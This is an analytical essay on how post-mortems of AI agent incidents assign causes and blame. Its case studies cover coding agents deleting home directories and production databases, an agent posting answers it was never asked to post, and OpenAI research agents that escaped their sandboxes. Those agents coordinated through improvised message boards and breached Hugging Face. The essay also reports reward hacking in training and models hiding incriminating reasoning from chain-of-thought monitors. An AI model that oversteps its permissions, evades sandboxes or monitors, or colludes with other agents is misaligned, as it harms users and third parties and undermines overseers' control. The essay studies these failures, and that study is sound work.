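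Teams usually call a task in a tracking system a ticket. It stays open, with somebody's name on it, until that person closes it. This system is meant to prevent the problem that health service staff reported in the survey behind *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (2025). The vast majority disagreed that their organisations reliably carried out recommendations or that these led to real improvements.

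### Four tests of a repair

A repair suits this system if it is a ticketable remediation, meaning that one person or team can own it, they know the limits of the work in advance, the work has an end, and somebody can check that the repair worked.

Suppose the shop has narrowed its token and moved its backups to another server. It now asks the agent to update some software, but the shop's network deliberately blocks the website that holds the update. The agent notices that the backup server has open internet access, logs in to it and downloads the file from there. Suppose the shop also reruns the task many times with different obstacles and finds that the model often works around them. The investigation then has two well-supported causes, a gap in the network rules and the model's disposition to work around obstacles.

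| Test | Block the agent's access to the backup server | Reduce the model's disposition to work around obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | The shop's network engineer | The developer, where several teams may share the work |
| Bounded work | One rule | Nobody knows in advance which changes to training will be enough |
| A finish | The rule is active | The behavior becomes rarer, with no obvious point at which to stop |
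| A check that it worked | The agent tries to connect and fails | Many runs on many kinds of obstacle, which give only an estimate |

The shop's most immediate difficulty is that it can't assign a task to the developer's staff. It can only send a report and hope the developer acts on it. Some developers publish their models' weights, so a company using such a model could retrain it, but that takes expertise and data that a small shop doesn't have.

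Even for the developer, who owns the model, changing its behavior is an open-ended task. Retraining adjusts the same weights that produce the rest of the model's behavior. Customers also want an agent to work around obstacles, for example by trying another copy if a download fails because a website is down. The developer therefore has to discourage the agent from evading deliberate blocks without teaching it to give up at the first error message. After OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o's flattery, it would be unwise to test only the behavior the retraining was meant to change. The developer has to train, test and release the new version, while the shop can add its network rule the same afternoon.

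Checking that retraining worked is the hardest part, even for a developer with plenty of time. Suppose the retrained model still evades a block once in every 200 attempts. It has about a 61% chance of passing 100 independent tests. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 consecutive tests without an evasion. Even these are informative only to the extent that the test obstacles resemble the ones customers' agents will meet.

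This comparison is somewhat unfair because it holds the model repair to a stricter standard than the network rule. The network rule passes its check if the agent can't reach the backup server. Nobody asks the engineer to prove that the agent has no other way around the block, and if someone did, the rule would probably fail too. The developer could make its own task just as narrow, for example by requiring the next version to evade fewer than one in 1,000 blocks on a fixed set of tests. That ticket would have an owner, a limit, a finish and a check. The shop can also write tickets about the model, such as sending the logs to the developer or comparing a rival model on the same tasks.

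So a tracking system can include model-level causes, but somebody has to do extra work to turn "the model tends to evade blocks" into a task that a team can close. The network rule doesn't need that work. Other causes can be at a disadvantage too. The shop originally had no separate backup because its staff were too busy to set one up, and "too busy" fails the same tests.

### How the list of repairs changes the list of causes

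A post-mortem form normally lists causes before repairs, but the engineer filling it in can see both sections from the start. Suppose the form requires a repair, an owner and a due date for every cause. The engineer's draft lists "The model tends to work around obstacles" as a cause. A colleague reviewing the draft asks what the repair is, and the engineer doesn't have one.

The engineer might delete the cause from the form, or move it to the background section, where it needs no repair. Perhaps more likely, the engineer will reword it. "The model tends to work around obstacles" becomes "the agent was able to reach the backup server", which describes the same event as a network fault and fits the repair already on the list. The engineer could also keep the cause and attach a weak repair, such as an instruction to the agent to respect network blocks. That may help, but if the engineer adds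 the instruction and closes the ticket without rerunning the task, the form will show a finished repair for a cause that may be just as strong as before.

No one has to be dishonest for this to happen. The reworded sentence is true, and the network rule is worth having. The harm comes later, when the shop counts the causes in a year's post-mortems to decide where to spend its money. It finds many network faults and hardly any problems with the model, so it buys better network controls and sees no reason to add a category to its form for the model's behavior.

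Some evidence suggests that forms and procedures influence what investigators recommend. *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (Lan et al., 2025) describes a health care project that standardised its review template, set aside time to develop recommendations, gave participants short lessons and tools, and had them classify each recommendation during the review. The share of recommendations aimed at the system rather than at individuals rose from 16% to 30% in 16 months. The project made all these changes together, so the template may explain only part of the increase. It also measured recommendations, so it can't show whether the investigators' view of the causes changed.

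For AI agents, the whole sequence is inferred from other industries. The Swedish researchers heard investigators describe stopping at causes they could fix, and the hospital researchers counted finished recommendations. Neither group watched engineers draft a post-mortem about an agent or compared an early draft with the published version. Drafts would be the best evidence, because the final text doesn't show which causes an engineer deleted or reworded.

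Part of the explanation can still be tested with published reports. A developer owns its model and can retrain it. If companies that use a model leave model-level causes out of post-mortems because they don't own it, developers should name such causes more often than those companies do. If developers also stop at the network rule, ownership can't be the main reason. They might stop there because a retrained model is hard to check, or because they have an interest in where the blame falls.

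## How blame moves between the user, the deploying company and the model

People who write incident reports often have something to lose from the findings. In the invented case, the engineer who never set up a separate backup would rather read that the agent misunderstood its instructions, while the company that sells the agent would rather read that the shop gave it too much access. Both statements are true, so each side can deflect blame without lying, just by choosing which cause to put first.

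### "Human error" and who ends up with it

Accident investigators used to end many reports at "human error". Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects to this in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*. He contrasts an old view, in which unreliable people spoil otherwise safe systems, with a new view, in which an error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system. On the new view, investigators start from the error and ask why the action made sense to the person at the time, given what that person could see and was trying to do. In the Cali crash, an investigator who stopped at "the pilot entered the wrong beacon" would miss that the chart and the computer disagreed.

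Software companies turned this idea into the blameless post-mortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* asks writers to assume that everyone involved meant well and acted reasonably on the information they had. One reason is that people who expect punishment hide what they know. Another is that a company can't "fix" people, only the systems and processes around them.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator, who may have had little control, absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its maker. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a crew used to automation suddenly had to fly by hand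 with confusing readings. Much of the public blame went to the pilots. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

Another crash shows how closely the causes that companies name can follow their interests. In November 2001, the co-pilot of American Airlines Flight 587 met turbulence from the aircraft ahead and used the pedals to swing the rudder hard from side to side until the tail fin broke off. The crash killed 265 people. American argued that Airbus had built an over-sensitive rudder control, and Airbus argued that American had taught its pilots to use the rudder too aggressively. In 2004, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which had no commercial stake in the finding, named the co-pilot's pedal movements as the probable cause and listed both the rudder design and the airline's training as contributing factors.

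### An operator that is also a product

An AI agent does an operator's work, so Dekker's question is worth asking about it. In the shop's case, the answer would include the instruction not to bother the staff and the old year in the database's name.

But an agent is also a company's product, like the DC-10's cargo door. A developer that retrains a model after an incident can change every copy its customers use, whereas an airline that retrains a pilot changes only that pilot.

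Google's reasons for blamelessness therefore apply poorly to a model. The developer can "fix" a model, even if the work is slow and hard to check. A model also has no job to lose, so the worry about frightened witnesses mostly disappears. Some of it remains, because when OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, the model learned to cheat without writing about it (Baker et al., 2025). This is a good reason to retrain a model carefully after an incident, but it doesn't justify leaving the model out of the report.

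Editing every sentence of a post-mortem by the same blameless rule can hide what the agent did. Suppose a draft of the shop's report includes "Maria gave the agent a token that could delete anything". A blameless editor changes it to "The agent's token could delete anything". This protects Maria and takes little away from the investigation, because the team can still ask how the shop issues its tokens. The next sentence is "The agent deleted the database without checking whether anyone was using it". Out of habit, the editor changes it to "The system permitted an unchecked deletion". This edit removes the behavior of a product from the report without protecting any person.

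A shop angry with its supplier can make the opposite error. If it treats the agent purely as a defective product, it may leave its own instruction not to bother the staff out of the investigation.

It helps to separate blame from cause. A court or an insurer may have to decide who pays, and may reasonably hold a customer responsible for ignoring a clear warning. But an engineer can't tell from that decision whether the model would do the same thing again. Companies know that a published report can influence who pays, and their public statements after agent incidents tend to mix blame with cause.

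### The file deletions in Codex

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models with Sol as the flagship. The next day Matt Shumer, the head of the AI company OthersideAI, reported that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer was using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in its high-autonomy Ultra mode for a cleanup task. A review sub-agent, a helper started by the main agent, got a folder's location wrong and ran a command that began erasing Shumer's home directory and everything in it. Shumer stopped the process, but it had already done a lot of damage.

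Other reports followed within days. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, recounts that the developer Bruno Lemos lost a live production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" unprompted. Another user, Joey Kudish, reported that Sol had deleted files it should have left alone.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave OpenAI's explanation on July 16. In a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports and that the deletions most commonly happened under three conditions:

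- The user had turned on full access mode and was running Codex without a sandbox and without auto review, a check on the agent's riskier actions.
- The model tried to override a setting called $HOME in order to define a temporary directory.
- The model made "an honest mistake" and deleted $HOME instead.

On a Mac or Linux computer, $HOME stands for the folder with the user's personal files. To run a program without touching those files, a programmer can point $HOME at an empty temporary folder, run the program, and delete the folder afterwards. If $HOME still points to the real folder when the cleanup command runs, the command erases the user's files.

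The missing sandbox is an environmental cause, and the evidence for it is good. Vaughan found no reported deletion in which Codex was running behind its sandbox or asking for approval. A sandbox that confines the agent to its project folder would have made the delete command in Shumer's case fail, so its absence passes NASA's test for a cause. However, Vaughan's finding doesn't show what the model tries to do inside a sandbox. A sandboxed agent may issue the same command and get an error, leaving its user with no deletion to report. OpenAI could learn more by counting the blocked attempts.

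OpenAI also didn't use its users' settings as an excuse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports the company's position that such deletions should not happen even in unprotected mode. Two of the three conditions describe what the model did, which is more than many post-mortems include.

OpenAI's phrase "honest mistake" classes the deletion as a mistake and not as misalignment. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated explanation, attributes the same events to "malfunction and misalignment". Neither description gives evidence of what the model recognised at the time. OpenAI's is more plausible for Shumer's case, since a confused folder name looks like a slip. But calling the mistake honest doesn't explain why the model reused the name of the user's own folder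 for scratch space, or why it ran an irreversible command without first checking its target.

The explanation also doesn't fit every case. Lemos lost a database because the model chose to run destructive tests, which doesn't require any confusion about $HOME. Sottiaux wrote "most commonly", so this case doesn't contradict the public explanation, but that explanation covers only the reports that look most like a slip and leaves out the one that looks most like overreach.

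### What OpenAI had already published about the model

OpenAI had described overreach a week earlier. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, contains two relevant sets of tests.

One set of tests measures whether a model can finish a coding task without overwriting changes a user has made in the same workspace. Sol scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at avoiding overwrites, and matched it on a combined measure of finishing the task and avoiding overwrites. OpenAI had given earlier models cautious instructions to keep their performance on this test high. It trained GPT-5.6 to do without them, while also making it more autonomous. These results would not have worried many readers, and the test doesn't cover folders outside the project. Still, one of OpenAI's first fixes after the deletions was to update the developer message, the standing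 instructions that Codex gives the model. OpenAI could run the task with and without the old cautious instructions to find out whether they would have saved Shumer's files.

In the other, more striking set of tests, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and Sol continue real coding sessions begun by its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor rated each continuation for misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. A 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking and disabling monitoring systems. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use of the model. It did not observe Sol taking any level 4 action, which would require a broader misaligned plan.

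In one session, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a remote server). Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. The invented shop's agent did much the same when it decided what "old" meant.

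OpenAI attributed misaligned behavior in coding mostly to the model's eagerness to finish the task, along with a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspected that part of the increase came from Sol's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings, and it had seen stronger effects when the system prompt told the model to keep going. This explanation combines a model-level cause with an environmental one. A team investigating the Codex deletions would therefore want to know which reasoning settings the users had chosen and whether Ultra mode's instructions encouraged persistence.

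None of this proves that overreach caused the deletions. OpenAI stressed that the absolute rates were low and warned that results from its own staff's sessions don't directly measure safety for outside customers. The simulation was also imperfect. When a model had to pick the real session from a real and a simulated one, it picked the simulated one 42% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time. Confusing one folder with another is also a different kind of error from picking three machines nobody named. But the card's description of the problem includes carelessness with actions that could destroy things beyond the task, and running a delete command without checking it is careless even if the error was an honest mistake.

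The problem also predates GPT-5.6. In its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, OpenAI warned that a simple request such as "clean the folder" could hide dangerous operations. It had found that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits, so it trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while it worked. In a forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student describes asking the app, running what the student calls "GPT Codex 5.4", to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. The student says it began deleting the whole C: drive, and about 700 gigabytes were gone before the student noticed.

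In its assessment before release, OpenAI described destructive actions as a property of its models. A week later, it explained particular deletions in terms of permissions and a slip. One can defend the difference, since the card is a long technical document and Sottiaux was writing a short post during an incident, for users who mainly needed to know how to avoid losing their files. OpenAI had also published the unflattering results itself and advised people to supervise the agent. But a user who read only the post would have learned that the deletions came from a rare slip, and not that the model was more likely than its predecessor to exceed its instructions.

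### The repairs to Codex

Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) reports that Sottiaux announced the first repairs in July and promised a detailed post-mortem. Two brief news summaries, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* and Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), describe later repairs. Some of these may be the repairs promised in July, now completed.

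| Repair | Reported by | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Update the developer message | Slashdot | Environment |
| Guide users towards safer permission modes | Slashdot | Environment |
| Add safeguards to the harness | Slashdot | Environment |
| Tell Codex not to reuse settings such as $HOME | Daily News | Environment |
| Strengthen automated checks on risky deletions | Daily News | Environment |
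| Check the target of a deletion before running it | Renascence | Environment |
| Stop users from turning on full access unintentionally | Renascence | Environment |
| Add safety training against destructive behavior | Daily News | Model |

The preceding theory would predict most of the list, but not the last row. OpenAI owns its model and reportedly retrained it. This one case supports the idea that ownership determines whether an investigation reaches the model. The order of the repairs also fits, because those OpenAI announced within the first days all changed the environment.

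Results for the next model suggest that training can reduce this tendency. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol did in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own Codex tasks. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, from the initial training data to how it scored the model's attempts. If the tendency can fall by half within two months of release, restrictions imposed by users are not the only way to limit it.

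That number may overstate the improvement. In the GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI's monitor judged misalignment from the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor worked the same way for Astra, it could have missed some misaligned behavior. The improvement is still probably real, because separate tests in realistic workplace settings also found Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

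An Anthropic model has made the same mistake as OpenAI's. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. Perhaps models from different companies learn the same careless habit from similar training, or perhaps home directories are easy to confuse with temporary ones. Investigators can't distinguish between these explanations by examining only one product's settings.

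### Amazon and the "user error"

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending stopped working in one region. The *Financial Times* reported the following February that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, was involved. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the newspaper had four unnamed sources, that the interruption lasted 13 hours, and that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. One source called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent decided to delete the system and build it again.

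Amazon published a correction that attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and denied that AI was the cause. It added that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action, and that the event was extremely limited. The Financial Times had described at least two outages. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, Amazon acknowledged a disruption to a single service.

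Amazon is right about the role, since the agent could not have deleted the system without the extra permissions. But saying "it could have happened with any tool" doesn't settle whether the agent's decision was also a cause. That depends on what would have happened if something else had held the same permissions. An experienced engineer with the power to delete a live system will usually look for a smaller repair first. If so, the outage required both the broad role and the agent's decision to start over. Amazon reportedly also called the AI's involvement a coincidence. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* replies that a person could have made this error, but in this case an AI agent made it.

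Amazon's fix was mandatory peer review, which The Decoder reports it introduced only after the incidents. The rule is sensible for both humans and agents, but it does not establish how often Kiro chooses to delete and rebuild when a small change would do. That frequency matters to every company that uses Kiro with its own permissions and review rules.

Elish's crumple zone fits this case closely. The user was an Amazon engineer, so Amazon had made the agent, deployed it and employed the person using it. It attributed the error to that person. This is also the opposite of a blameless post-mortem, at least in public. Amazon's internal report may be more balanced, but the company never published it. In March 2026 Amazon issued another rebuttal, about incidents on its shopping site, and the newsletter Last Week in AWS counted two "Correcting the Financial Times" posts in three weeks. Amazon sells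 AI agents, so it has an obvious reason to care about such headlines. Its statement about the engineer's error could still be true, but it is weak evidence about anything beyond the permissions.

### PocketOS and its suppliers

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their businesses. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

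The details resemble those of the invented shop. The AI Incident Database records that the agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it used a token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume. According to Particle News' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, the agent had found the token while working, and Railway's interface did not require confirmation. PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, and its customers lost access to reservations.

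In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the victim in this case, attributes the loss to "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors" and introduces the story as one about Cursor's agent and Railway's interface. These causes are real, but they lie outside PocketOS, which, like any customer, had some say in where it kept its tokens and backups. Railway later recovered the data from its own off-site copies, added a delay before deletions become permanent, and patched the old interface that the agent had used.

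Unlike Amazon, Crane focused on the agent's behavior. He asked it for an explanation, and a report in the AI Incident Database quotes the reply. The agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation and had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. It also wrote that it should have asked instead of acting on its own to fix a mismatch in login details.

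This "confession" is probably accurate about what the agent failed to check, since the logs can confirm that much, but it is poor evidence about why. A model that gets an angry question about a disaster will produce a plausible apology, and it writes that apology after the event, from the same logs that everyone else can read. An investigator would still have to find out whether Opus 4.6 often guesses in this situation, whether Cursor's instructions encouraged guessing, and whether the model would use any token it found. Railway's delay will protect only the data of customers who use Railway.

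Crane's account also complicates the idea about ownership. PocketOS's founder wrote at length about the model's conduct even though the company could not retrain the model to correct it. A customer with a grievance has a reason to describe the agent's behavior, just as a company that sells agents has a reason to describe the permissions.

### Advice that exposed data at Meta

In March 2026, *The Information* reported an incident at Meta that began when an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague asked an AI agent to analyze the question, and the agent posted an answer to the forum without checking with the colleague first. The agent itself deleted nothing and gave no one access to data, but the employee followed its wrong answer, and for about two hours engineers could see a large amount of company and user data they had no permission to see.

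Meta confirmed the incident and told *The Verge* that nobody had mishandled user data. It said that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, that the agent had only replied, and that the engineer could have prevented the exposure by checking more. All of this may be correct. An engineer who changes access settings on a bot's advice should check the advice, and a system that lets one person expose so much data has a problem that no model can fix.

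But this explanation stops at the nearest human and doesn't count posting the reply as an action. The colleague had asked for an analysis, not a public answer. If the agent had shown the colleague its draft, someone might have noticed the error before anyone acted on it. Meta could require approval before any agent posts to the forum, which would prevent unapproved posts there. It would still need to find out why the agent took a request for analysis as permission to publish, because the same agent may take a request to review a settings change as permission to make it.

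## OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026: repairs followed by a worse incident

Most post-mortems of agent incidents describe a single event, so a reader can't tell whether the repairs would have stopped the same model from doing it again. A series of incidents at OpenAI is an exception. Between May and July 2026, agents that the company was training and testing repeatedly got around the limits of their environment. Staff noticed three times. After the third time, they repaired the environment and restarted the tests. Within a week, the agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

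OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, 2026, with dates for what its agents did and what its staff noticed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, appeared the same day. Two METR staff investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not examine how the models were trained, so most of what is known about the earlier events, and everything known about the training, comes from OpenAI.

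### The test and its sandbox

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and prove it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", data it could not otherwise see. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capability, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

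Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. The agents needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a program that downloads software packages and keeps copies on a server. Many agents shared one login for it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all used the same server and could write to it as well as read from it.

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the Codex deletions.

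### May: notes on a shared server

The first signs came from ordinary training tasks. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files in Google Drive, but it had no internet access and could not reach them. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. It failed, but it left a file on the server.

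Four days later, another agent was missing a file of protein data. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own, until the server held what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents' shared login allowed them to write files, so they didn't have to exploit any flaw to build it.

By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

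So two weeks after the first note, someone at OpenAI knew that agents were getting out of their sandboxes and communicating through a channel nobody had given them. OpenAI does not describe any repair or investigation in response. The research model continued to train while the flaw was still open and the board was still up.

Nobody seems to have asked whether training was teaching the models to do this. May was the best time to ask, because the research model was still in training and might have been earning rewards for such behavior. However, the team had seen only a few strange events among a vast number of training attempts, and OpenAI's monitoring of its models' chains of thought focused more on coding by its own staff than on training and testing.

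### June 27: an alert with a ready explanation

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network, and responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

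OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so signs of hacking during the test look normal. In Rasmussen's terms, the responders had found a familiar explanation. It didn't account for attacks on the package server and the research network, because only the software in the agents' tasks was theirs to attack. Once the responders had established what the agents were doing, the next question was why agents with assigned targets were attacking the equipment that ran the test.

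Nobody addressed any of the causes at this point. The agents kept control of Artifactory for another week and used the board to exchange commands, results and login details.

### July 4 to 7: repairs to the server

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the Artifactory server and it went down. The next day, responders found a user account that no staff member had created, and add-on programs that let agents run their own commands on the server. The responders took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

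By the end of July 6, OpenAI had removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the parts of Artifactory that contained the flaw, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. It had also replaced the server with a newly built one and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

The repairs were made quickly and were the kind that can be filed as tickets. They seemed to work at first. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed.

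But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time, or did not understand its significance. Responders had identified the board on June 27, so the company had this information but lost track of it. The board was also the finding that pointed most directly to the models, because it was a sign that many agents were looking for the same thing, whereas an administrator's account on a server is a security problem whoever creates it.

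METR later asked for the transcript of the agent that OpenAI believes was the first to gain administrator rights. In its chain of thought, the agent finds the board and notes that agents on different tasks are trying to help one another. A responder who wanted to know why this agent took over the server could have learned about the board from that transcript alone.

| Before July 5 | What responders changed | After the restart |
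|---|---|---|
| Agents shared one login for Artifactory | They removed it from new jobs | The basic access needed to install packages was enough to leave messages |
| A flaw gave agents administrator rights | They blocked the affected parts | Agents reached the internet through a different, unknown flaw |
| Agents had a message board | They erased it along with the old server | Agents started at least two new boards on July 8 |
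| ExploitGym included tasks no model had ever solved | Nothing | These tasks dominated the main new board |
| The research model tended to work around obstacles | Nothing | It drove most of the attack |

### July 8 to 20: the breach

The earliest agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. Roughly three hours later, agents were on the public internet again.

The new message boards appeared later on July 8. According to METR, the agent that founded the main one didn't know another already existed. It had spent hours on a task it eventually judged impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same server, and left a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on its board. Erasing the old board had removed the messages, but agents came up with the idea of a message board again at least twice within about a day.

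Between July 10 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems by exploiting flaws in them and using login details they found that users had exposed online. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from initial access to one server to administrator-level control over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

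OpenAI did not know its agents were involved when Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19, agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own cloud systems and set off an alert. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on July 20 the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. Forlini (2026) puts the delay at a week in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

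This time OpenAI responded on a much larger scale. It blocked ExploitGym completely, removed Artifactory from the research environment and at first denied its research jobs all outbound network access. By July 25 it had also stopped all training and use of the research model. Withdrawing the dangerous model did not yet explain why it had behaved as it did.

### How OpenAI's explanation changed

In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) presented the breach mainly as a security incident that showed how capable its models had become. The models had combined an unknown flaw with others to reach Hugging Face. OpenAI's main lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with capabilities. Four of the five actions it announced concerned infrastructure, the investigation with Hugging Face, the software flaw, and giving Hugging Face better access to OpenAI's models for defence. The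 fifth concerned stronger protections for training and testing, and included the need to improve the models' alignment (how well their behavior matches what people want from them). OpenAI also called the models "hyperfocused" on solving the test, but didn't explain how they had become so.

The August report has separate chapters on security and the models' behavior. The planned repairs include changes to the servers, monitoring, early training data, rewards and the tests that models must go through. A later OpenAI page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, acknowledges that the company first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and later came to see that models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks had driven it.

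Part of this change is a matter of time. An engineer can identify an open network path in hours, whereas OpenAI's study of the models covered millions of past attempts. So a first account can reasonably concentrate on the environment, as long as the investigation continues. But after the July 4 outage, OpenAI restarted the tests within three days, and it describes no study of the models' behavior in between.

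The August report has different gaps. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report includes almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words and none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. The missing employee reasoning matters more here, because METR published some of the models' reasoning, but nobody has published an explanation of the advice on June 27.

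Commercial pressure may be part of the answer. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* story from September 29. According to the newspaper, two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. This doesn't show why the on-call staff let the run continue in June, but it describes a company in which stopping a test risked delaying a release. OpenAI's report does not mention the warnings. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, so it may publish more.

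### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched the chains of thought, actions and answers from past training and test runs to find out where the behavior came from. It found that several kinds of unwanted behavior had grown more common or more serious during the training that led to the research model.

The first was cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a positive reward. Cheating became more frequent over the training runs that contributed to the incident, although most of it was milder, such as finding an answer on a public website.

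Models also learned to probe and exploit their environment, especially when a tool they expected was missing or broken. One agent had to make a social media post display a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and used that control to change the time. OpenAI says the model received a positive reward in cases like these, and that such probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model.

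The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant in the run that OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. It believes that they generalised from this to improvising their own channels when the tool was switched off, and training then reinforced the habit.

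In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) calls the training result the most uncomfortable finding in the report. It is also the part that no outsider has checked. OpenAI chose which runs to show, searched them for behavior it already knew about, and did not compare the research model with one trained on the same tasks without the faulty rewards. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the behavior grew during training and that training sometimes rewarded it, but can't show how much of the July attack those rewards explain. Still, the model had practised leaving notes on Artifactory in training, and that is probably related to why it did so in July.

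The finding also makes it harder to separate causes in the environment from causes in the model. A broken task or an open server is a fault in the environment. But if the model trains there and is rewarded for exploiting the fault, it develops a disposition that it carries to the next environment. Fixing the server in July could not undo what the model had learned from it in May and June.

### Impossible tasks, long budgets and a short prompt

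Many of the agents on the message board had a task they couldn't solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but METR reports that the test's creators think 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way.

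OpenAI also let some agents write far more reasoning text than its products allow, to measure the limit of their abilities. The longer agents could work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and eventually join the board.

Both are environmental causes, since they are part of the task OpenAI set. They suggest an easy repair: removing the 198 tasks. But customers also set impossible tasks, usually without knowing it, and a model that responds to one by attacking the server will do so outside ExploitGym too. OpenAI observed that its models rarely gave up on a task. If the models had reported "I don't think this can be done", the 198 tasks would have been a minor fault in a test.

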